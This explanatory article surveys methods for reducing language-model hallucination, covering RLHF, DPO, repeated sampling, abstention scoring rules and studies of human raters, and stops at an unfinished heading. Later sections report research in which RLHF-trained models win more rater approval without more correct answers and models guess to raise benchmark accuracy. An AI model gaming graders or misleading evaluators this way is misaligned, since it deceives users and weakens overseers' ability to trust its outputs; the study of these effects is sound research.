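# Reducing hallucination by human-feedback training and by sampling several responses: how the methods work and where they stop working

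## Background: hallucination, preference training and repeated sampling

Large language models produce text by predicting it piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. The text is fluent even when that writing did not contain the fact a user asks for. A hallucination is a fluent but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

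Developers commonly use two methods to reduce hallucination. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. The second method leaves the model unchanged, samples several responses to the same question, and uses their agreement to choose an answer or flag a doubtful one. The birthday question shows why this is useful. If a model gives three different dates, at least two must be wrong, and we can tell that without knowing the right one.

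### What counts as a hallucination

An intrinsic hallucination is an error that contradicts a text the user supplied. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary saying that the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the original article says the agency approved it in 2019. A reader can catch this error by checking the summary against the article. An extrinsic hallucination does not contradict any supplied text, so catching it takes knowledge of the world. The taxonomy's example is the sentence "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885", about an animal that never existed.

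Two related terms, faithfulness and factuality, name the standard that an answer fails. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines faithfulness as consistency with a given source and factuality as correspondence to the real world. An answer can meet one standard and fail the other. In an example from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a document places the latest Summer Olympics in Cape Town, and the user asks where the 2024 games took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is factual but unfaithful because it contradicts the document.

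Bang and colleagues would go further and remove factuality from the definition. They define an extrinsic hallucination as a statement inconsistent with the model's training data, so a model whose training text ends in 2023 is out of date, not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the most recent host. They draw this distinction because the two problems have different remedies. A model can avoid a hallucination by abstaining, for example by replying "I don't know", but it needs new information to supply a missing fact. However, outsiders can seldom inspect a model's training data, and Bang and colleagues themselves have to use Wikipedia as a stand-in. A wrong answer also misleads readers even if the training text contained the same mistake. The broad definition, which counts any false or unsupported statement as a hallucination, covers both cases and fits the usual practice of grading short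 answers against a reference answer.

For repeated sampling, the distinction between arbitrary and systematic errors matters more. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use the word confabulation for claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib under identical instructions, a model sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes names G12D. Farquhar and colleagues separate confabulations from systematic errors, such as a common misconception absorbed from the training text or a repeated failure of reasoning. A wrong answer that a model gives in every sample is called a self-consistent error. Comparing samples can expose a confabulation when the answers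 disagree, but it cannot expose a self-consistent error because the answers are all the same.

Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and over ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Comparing these samples would have flagged a possible error, but a majority vote would still have returned a wrong number because the model never gave the correct answer, 1.

### Why one prompt gives different answers

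A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. A program then picks one token, appends it, and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

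where $s_i$ is the $i$-th token and $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it.

The program usually picks the next token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. At temperature $T$, the program raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities stay the same, so the program picks something other than the most probable token half the time. At 0.1, the most probable token's probability rises to over 99%, and at zero the program always picks it. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so one different pick early on can change the whole answer. For example, once a birthday starts with "15", a month has to follow.

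Farquhar and colleagues sample ten answers at temperature 1 to measure how much they vary, and one at 0.1 as an estimate of the model's best answer. Other methods sample several answers and keep one. Self-consistency keeps the most frequent answer, and best-of-n keeps whichever of $n$ responses a separate scoring model rates highest.

A base model, which is trained only to predict text, can make errors even if its training text contains none. Kalai and colleagues prove this for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, where no pattern links the name to the date. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The share of facts seen once is an estimate of how much the model has never seen, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The result applies to models that reproduce the statistics of their training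 text. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would avoid these errors, so later training could in principle avoid them too.

### Post-training: from examples to rewards

Post-training is all the training that follows text prediction. One of its main tools, reinforcement learning, adjusts a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. In a game the reward can be the score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for "a good answer". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the main reason for learning the reward from people, and traces the idea to work in 2011 on learning from pairwise preferences. People also find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an excellent one.

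The standard recipe for preference training of language models comes from Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, hiring about 40 contractors as labellers and training the model in three steps.

1. Labellers wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
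2. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, from 6 pairs for four answers to 36 for nine. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
3. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning raised the probability of high-scoring answers. This step used no new human labels.

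The second step rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It converts a difference in reward into a probability of winning. If answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, a labeller prefers the first with probability $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to minimise

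$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all pairs. A one-point lead for the preferred answer costs 0.31, and a one-point lead for the wrong one costs 1.31, so the loss pushes the two scores apart in the direction the labeller chose. Truth enters this formula only as far as labellers notice it and prefer it. The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, where coin-flipping would give 50%.

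In the third step the model, now with adjustable parameters $\theta$, becomes a "policy" $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the model writes. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model was trained only on answers like those of the starting model, and its scores become unreliable for answers that are very different. Without the penalty, training may also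 collapse onto a few high-scoring answers and lose the variety of the original, which would matter when comparing samples later.

The objective has an exact solution. The optimal policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this equation for the reward, expressing it in terms of the model's own probabilities. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), therefore trains the model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its single loss still includes the human comparisons and the penalty for drift.

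### Scoring a model on 100 questions

Whether these methods reduce hallucination depends on how it is measured. For example, a hypothetical model answers 40 of 100 factual questions correctly, answers 15 wrongly and abstains on 45. After further training, it attempts 35 of the questions on which it used to abstain, getting 10 right and 25 wrong.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / abstained | 40 / 15 / 45 | 50 / 40 / 10 |
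| Accuracy (correct, of all questions) | 40% | 50% |
| Abstention rate (of all questions) | 45% | 10% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 15% | 40% |
| Wrong, of attempted questions | 27% | 44% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 80% |

Accuracy has risen by ten points, but the hallucination rate has also risen under every definition. A leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy would show this as an improvement, which gives developers an incentive to train models that guess.

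Published papers call each of the last three rows "the hallucination rate". *HalluLens* divides wrong answers by attempted questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a 6,000-question test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. The two formulas can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A model that answered 95 of the 100 questions correctly and the other 5 wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 5% by the *HalluLens* formula and 100% by the *AA-Omniscience* formula.

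The same thing happens with real models. In the results of Jackson and colleagues, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort reached 39% accuracy with a hallucination rate of 81%, while the smaller Claude 4.5 Haiku reached 16% with a rate of 26%. Haiku's rate was lower because it attempted fewer questions. Leaving partly correct answers aside, the figures imply that about 58% of its attempts were wrong, against 56% of GPT-5's. Scores have since risen a great deal, but high accuracy and a low hallucination rate still do not go together. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, as of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so about 12% of its answers are wrong, which is more than half of the 21% it does not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and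 LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest, at 8%.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated or implied confidence and the share of its answers that are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. After its extra training, the invented model gets 50 of its 90 attempts right, or 56%, so it would be badly overconfident if it attached 80% confidence to each. Post-training can cause such a gap. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model's probabilities closely match its success rate and that the match is worse after reinforcement learning.

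Good calibration alone is not enough to catch errors. If the invented model attached 56% confidence to every answer, it would be almost perfectly calibrated, but those figures would not show a user which 40 answers were wrong. A detector gives each answer a suspicion score, which might come from the spread of meanings among several samples (semantic entropy) or from a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well these scores separate wrong answers from right ones. The 50 right and 40 wrong answers form 2,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. If the wrong answer gets the higher score in 1,600 of these pairs, the AUROC is 0.8. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

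### Generality and scale

A remedy can improve all these numbers in one experiment and still be of limited use. One reason is that the gain may not hold for other tasks, domains or models. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, counted fabrications on tasks such as summarisation, where a labeller can check the output against the supplied text. The labeller has no such text for a question about a stranger's birthday, so success at summarisation is weak evidence of success on questions like that.

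The other limit is scale, because a method may become too expensive or less effective as models, texts and budgets grow. People must be paid to read and compare answers, and longer or more specialised answers take them more time. Generating ten samples takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and a page-long biography contains many separate claims, each of which may need its own samples. Extra samples also stop helping when they all repeat the same wrong answer.

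## Why reward training was expected to reduce fabrication

The main argument for using rewards against hallucination concerns questions like the one about a stranger's birthday, where the answer has to come from what the model absorbed in training. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument at Berkeley in April 2023, in a talk titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, wrote it out at greater length the same month. It has three premises:

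1. The model carries information about whether it knows an answer.
2. The people who write example answers know different things from the model, so imitating them teaches it to guess.
3. A reward that ranks right answers above hedges, and hedges above wrong answers, can teach the model when to abstain.

Schulman pictured a trained model as containing a graph of facts, and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) as teaching the model to read answers off that graph. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported two of his examples. If a labeller writes that the genre of Star Wars is sci-fi, a model that already contains this fact learns to answer from its stored facts. But if a labeller writes that the spin-off film about Han Solo was called *Solo*, and the model's training text never mentioned the film, the model learns to produce a title it has no basis for.

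In the second case, Goldberg says, the model may memorise that one title, which does little harm or good. It may instead generalise, which developers want it to do, but then it learns to make something up whenever it lacks an answer. The labeller did nothing wrong, but could not see what the model knew. Training a small model to copy a larger one's answers creates the same mismatch. Goldberg expects the small model to make up answers where only the larger one knew the facts, and perhaps to say "I don't know" where only the small one knows them.

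Reward training avoids the mismatch because the model writes its own answers and the grader judges them. Invented answers are mostly wrong, so they lose reward over many questions, and nobody has to find out beforehand what the model knows. Imitation still has to come first, since a model that never writes "I don't know" can never earn a reward for it. Schulman therefore wanted some of the example answers to express doubt, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake. Once the model had learned to write such answers, reward training would teach it when to use them.

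### Whether a model can tell what it knows

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) defines how well a model knows the answer to a question as the share of its answers that are right when many are sampled at temperature 1. A model that gives the right answer in nine samples out of ten knows it to degree 0.9. The Anthropic team then looked for signs of this quantity in base models of up to 52 billion parameters.

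In one test, the researchers asked the model to write an answer and then estimate the probability that it was correct. The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems, short programs and guessing the last word of a passage. Answers that the model rated above 50% were right more often than its answers overall. Its ratings were more accurate when the researchers also showed it several of its other samples. Judging its own answers is still difficult for a model, because it tends to find its own samples plausible.

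In another test, they trained an extra output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. After training on trivia only, this output could partly separate the mathematics and programming questions that the model could answer from those it could not, but its probabilities were badly calibrated on these tasks.

Such a predictor appears to learn something specific to its own model, not just which questions are hard for everyone. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text, and found that each model's own predictor predicted it somewhat better than the other model's predictor did.

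The difference was small. General difficulty is also useful information, but a model cannot use it to tell when an easy fact was missing from its training text.

Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models after RLHF. The models' probabilities seemed miscalibrated, but adjusting a single temperature setting made them fairly well calibrated on several tests, so the training had distorted the probabilities without destroying the information in them. More recently, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal features as the reward in a training method against hallucination, which would be pointless if those features held no information about truth. Schulman's premise looks right in a weak form. Models do have information about what is true, but it is less dependable on unfamiliar kinds of question, where hallucination is most likely.

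### What imitation teaches

Readers raised two objections to Goldberg's claim that imitation teaches guessing. One reader cited the InstructGPT results, in which the model trained only on example answers hallucinated less than both the base model and the models trained with RLHF. But those results come from tasks that supply a text, and Goldberg's argument is about questions without one. Another reader doubted that the problem remains when training adjusts the whole network, because the model could then add *Solo* to the facts it stores, as it does when it learns from ordinary text.

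*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) tested this by varying how many fine-tuning examples contained facts that were new to the model. The model learned these examples more slowly than those that matched its existing knowledge. Hallucinations became rarer at first, then more common as the model eventually learned the new facts. This supports Schulman's claim, but the damage depends on how long training runs, and a developer who stops early avoids much of it.

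Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) found in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model's answers to questions outside its knowledge tended to resemble the answers given in the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. If those answers are specific and confident, the model answers other questions it knows nothing about in the same way, but if developers relabel the examples "I don't know", it learns to say that instead.

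This is good evidence that imitation can teach guessing, but it counts against Goldberg's stronger conclusion that developers *must* use reinforcement learning. Developers can first test which examples the model does not know and then write the imitation data to fit. Reward training still has the advantage of adapting to each model automatically, while relabelled data fits only the model that the developers tested.

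### When a guess pays

Whether a reward teaches abstention depends on its size as well as its direction. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs $c$, and abstaining earns $r$. If the model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for giving it is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-c) = p(1+c) - c$$

Answering beats abstaining when this exceeds $r$, which means

$$p > \frac{r+c}{1+c}$$

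With no credit for abstaining ($r = 0$), the threshold is 0 for $c = 0$, 50% for $c = 1$ and 75% for $c = 3$. The expected reward for answering works out as follows:

| Chance of being right | $c = 0$ | $c = 1$ | $c = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365 | +0.003 | −0.99 | −2.99 |
| 40% | +0.4 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60% | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 80% | +0.8 | +0.6 | +0.2 |

The column for $c = 0$ is ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Every entry is positive, so even a random guess at a stranger's birthday scores higher on average than "I don't know". Credit for abstaining can replace the penalty. With $c = 0$ the threshold is $r$, so 75% credit for abstaining sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3.

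The rule also shows why a model needs some information about which of its answers are likely to be right. Suppose $c = 3$ and a model would get 50 of 100 questions right. If it cannot tell which questions it is likely to get right, each answer has a 50% chance of being right, and the best policy is to abstain on all 100. If it can pick out 50 questions on which it is right 90% of the time, it answers those, gets 45 right and 5 wrong, and abstains on the rest.

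Schulman's premise fixes only the order of the three rewards, so the threshold above which guessing is better rewarded than hedging can be any number between 0 and 1. It equals the reward gap between a hedge and a wrong answer, divided by the gap between a right answer and a wrong one. Suppose labellers prefer right answers to hedges 88% of the time, and hedges to wrong answers 73% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, these are gaps of two points and one point, so a right answer gets 3, a hedge 1 and a wrong answer 0. Guessing then earns a higher average reward than hedging when the chance of being right is above one in three. This threshold results from how consistently the labellers agreed, not from anyone's choice, and it would be the same for a film title and a drug dose.

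According to The Decoder, Schulman said that a reward model fitted to rankings does not effectively measure how much better one answer is than another. He also warned that human approval depends on "what's convincing, what sounds right". If labellers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedge, the threshold drops below zero and the model learns always to guess. His later talk, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023), described the whole method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the goal and the result.

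### Why text prediction produces false facts

Schulman's argument is about what fine-tuning does to a model, while Kalai and colleagues ask why a base model makes things up before any fine-tuning. Their bound for facts that appear once in the training text follows from a more general theorem, which relates a model's errors in writing to its errors in recognising true statements.

Imagine a long list of statements. Half are true ones drawn from the same source as the training text, and half are false but plausible ones picked at random. To use the model as a classifier, call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible false statements. Then

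$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

$\text{err}$ is the probability that the model writes something false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate on the list ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The fraction is tiny for birthdays because each person has 364 wrong dates. The last term, $\delta$, compares the total probability of the above-threshold statements under the model with their total under the training distribution.

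The factor of two comes from the way the list mixes true and false statements. Each false statement has a weight of $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ in the list, and the classifier wrongly accepts one only if the model writes it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice that weight. The classifier can also wrongly reject a true statement because the model gives it too little probability. When $\delta$ is small, the model still has to put about as much total probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. There are too few true statements to account for that probability, so most of it goes to false ones.

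Training on text prediction keeps $\delta$ small. If the model gave the above-threshold statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling them would improve its predictions, and training would tend to make that correction. A good text predictor is therefore calibrated in this limited sense. Where the facts follow no pattern, the model cannot separate true statements from false ones, and the theorem then implies that it will write false ones. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling does follow patterns. Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, since the proof already covers such answers.

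A model that stops making these errors has to give up calibration in the sense of $\delta$, which concerns how often the model writes a statement. But it could write "I don't know" in place of a date it holds with 40% confidence and still report the 40% if someone asked.

### Benchmarks as an incentive to guess

If later training can escape the theorem, hallucination must persist for another reason. Kalai and colleagues blame the benchmarks developers use to compare models. Of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its rubric could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers choose data, training methods and models partly by such scores, so they tend to select for guessing even when they don't intend to.

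In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by two percentage points. If each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 1, o4-mini scores −51 per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4. If each wrong answer loses 3, they score −201 and −56. Under either penalty, both models would have done better by abstaining on every question, which scores 0.

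The comparison shows that the incentive exists, but not how much hallucination it causes. OpenAI released the more cautious model despite its slightly lower accuracy, so developers can choose a model that would rank lower on an accuracy leaderboard. To measure the effect, someone would have to compare models that developers selected by different scoring rules but otherwise built the same way.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold in each question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This penalty comes from solving the rule derived above, and it equals 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper mistakenly prints 2 for 75%.) Several human exams have used such penalties, including earlier versions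 of the American SAT. Researchers had also tried them on language models, but mostly in specialised hallucination tests and without stating the penalty in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues want the rule stated openly and built into the benchmarks that developers already compete on.

Stating the penalty for a wrong answer matters because no single penalty suits every question. A made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for a lift. If the test states the penalty, one model can do well at every setting by changing how often it abstains. Without that information, it can lose points merely because it abstains too often or too rarely for the penalty used.

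Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard produced fewer errors than the model's plain answers but lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the instructions stated a penalty of 1 for each error, the safeguard raised every model's score, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

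The safeguard also raised scores by one or two points when the instructions stated that errors carried no penalty. That result is weaker evidence about abstention, because in this condition the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The results at high penalties are stronger evidence. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they kept answering when abstaining would have scored higher. Stating the penalty made the models abstain more, but not nearly enough. Yet a second answer from the same model improved the scores, which suggests that the models had information about their own errors and failed to use it. Training might help them use it. One method that rewards accurate statements of confidence cut calibration error by up to 90%, according to MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*.

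Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users seldom state a threshold when they ask a question. A model could learn to follow a stated threshold in tests and still have no good default for ordinary conversation.

### Zero errors, and who decides what is an error

Santosh Vempala, who wrote the 2025 paper with Kalai and colleagues, said in a talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination "all the way down to zero". This is logically possible, since a model that always abstains states nothing false. The practical question is how many right answers a model has to give up to get there. In the example with 100 questions, the model kept 45 of its 50 right answers and still made 5 errors. To remove those 5, it would need either a better estimate of which answers are right or a higher threshold, and with a higher threshold it would lose more right answers.

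OpenAI's summary offers some encouragement, because recognizing the limits of one's knowledge can take less ability than knowing the answers. A small model that has learned no Māori can respond to a question in Māori with "I don't know", while a model that has learned a little has the harder task of judging each answer.

A more serious objection is that a scoring rule does not determine which statements are true. The theorem assumes that statements have already been divided into valid and false ones. It builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala that does not use truth in the usual sense. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in this framework, a statement is a fact if it belongs to the range of documents that the training text comes from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that Wikipedia does not contain, even if it is true.

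Benchmarks have answer keys, but training on ordinary requests usually relies on a fallible grader, which weakens the penalty for errors. Suppose errors lose 3 points, but the grader accepts half of all wrong answers as right. A wrong answer then earns $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 3 = -1$ on average, and the threshold for guessing falls from 75% to 50%. If the grader accepts three-quarters of wrong answers, their average reward is zero, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than declining to answer, whatever threshold the instructions state. In RLHF, the threshold a model learns therefore depends on how often the labellers notice that a fluent answer is false.

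## Whether human raters reward truth

Schulman's argument works only if graders rank correct answers above hedges and hedges above wrong answers. In RLHF the graders are people, who often have only a few minutes for each answer, and a reward model that learns to predict their choices. The first results were encouraging, but many came from tasks where false statements are fairly easy to spot.

### The early evidence

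On tasks where the output should contain only information from a supplied text, such as summarisation, Ouyang and colleagues found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because InstructGPT had first learned to imitate example answers. A table in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a post from January 2022, adds a model that only imitated:

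| Measure | GPT-3 | Imitation only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information, on tasks with a supplied text | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Score on TruthfulQA (higher is better) | 22% | 21% | 41% |

The post's 17% for InstructGPT is lower than the paper's 21%, but by either figure, the model trained only by imitation made things up less than half as often. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT's answers overall. InstructGPT also went through an imitation stage, so preference training probably undid part of the improvement from imitation.

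The labellers may have been following OpenAI's instructions. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first while producing the training data, and to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations.

The second row of the table favours preference training. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, such as that coughing can stop a heart attack. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, 52% of the largest imitation-only model's answers were true, but only 27% were both true and informative, so nearly half of its true answers were uninformative. The figures for the largest InstructGPT model were 71% and 69%. It had learned to say something useful without repeating the myth. Raters can reward this kind of improvement because many of them will recognise a common myth.

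Neither test provides much evidence about the stranger's birthday. Summarisation, extraction and questions about a supplied passage made up about 9% of the prompts in the comparison data. Questions without a passage made up 12%, and open-ended writing 46%.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model on nine internal tests of factual accuracy. The accompanying system card reports the same 19-point gain in avoiding hallucination on open questions, and a 29-point gain on tasks with a supplied text. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 have different base models, so these figures don't isolate the effect of RLHF.

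TruthfulQA gives a cleaner comparison, because OpenAI tested GPT-4 on it before and after RLHF. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the trained model did much better. GPT-4 still missed details, such as when it was asked for the surname of an American guitarist and singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor, and chose Presley over Perkins. On multiple-choice exam questions, the two models scored equally well on average. RLHF seems to have made GPT-4 better at rejecting plausible falsehoods without adding much to its knowledge.

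Post-training also damaged GPT-4's calibration, as charts reprinted by Kalai and colleagues show. Other models can be affected too. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), which covers more than 650 experiments, found that text prediction alone produces good calibration over the meanings of answers and that post-training can break it. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that standard post-training failed to make models more accurate and often led them to state more falsehoods.

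### What a quality score measures

A rater who gives one overall score has to weigh truth against other qualities. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tried to measure these weights. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and the rest by four language models. One group of crowdworkers scored each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. Another group marked the same texts for ten kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

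Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, far more than factual errors or misstatements of the supplied text. If a refusal lowers the score more than a false statement does, a model trained on such scores does best by always answering. Raters might penalize a model less for admitting it doesn't know a birthday than for refusing to write a product description, but a reward model would need examples of both to learn the difference.

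The crowdworkers also found it hard to judge facts separately from general quality. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a text that answered a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although a text's accuracy doesn't depend on the request. Agreement between raters was lowest for factual errors, at 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and highest for refusals, at 0.94.

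In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone. Hidden instructions told the models to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. This produced 1,500 texts, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and they missed the most in the assertive texts. Crowdworkers thought the cautious texts contained more factual errors than texts in the normal tone, while the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

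Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. Better texts may also sound more assertive, so this doesn't prove that tone raises the score. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose texts got the same quality scores. They call this finding preliminary because the models also differ in other ways.

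### More approval for the same number of right answers

Showing that RLHF makes falsehoods harder to catch requires comparing the same model before and after training, with human raters and a reliable answer key. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison on two tasks. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to test it.

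The raters had a reason to be careful, because all of them earned more for correct judgements. The 35 people who judged the arguments were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. The 10 who judged the programs were engineering or computer science students with Python experience.

Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with each of two reward models. One had learned from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models. The other had learned from people who judged arguments about these passages without a time limit. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which imitated how raters checked programs in a pilot study. In all three cases, approval rose while correctness hardly changed.

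| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. Laziness among the raters can't explain it either, because they used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model.

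These acceptance rates strongly affect the incentive to guess. Suppose again that a wrong answer loses 3 points when the rater catches it and earns 1 when the rater accepts it. If raters accept 41% of wrong answers, a wrong answer scores −1.36 on average, and guessing has a positive expected score when the chance of being right is above 58%. If they accept 65%, the average is −0.40 and the threshold falls to 29%. A developer who collected new ratings after RLHF would therefore reward riskier guesses than before, under the same scoring rules.

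The models had only 7 billion parameters, and the time limits were short, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models and raters. Wen and colleagues did not test how the results change with more skilled raters. But Chatbot Arena is a widely used source of preferences, and the result did not require a reward designed to encourage deception.

### Agreement with the user

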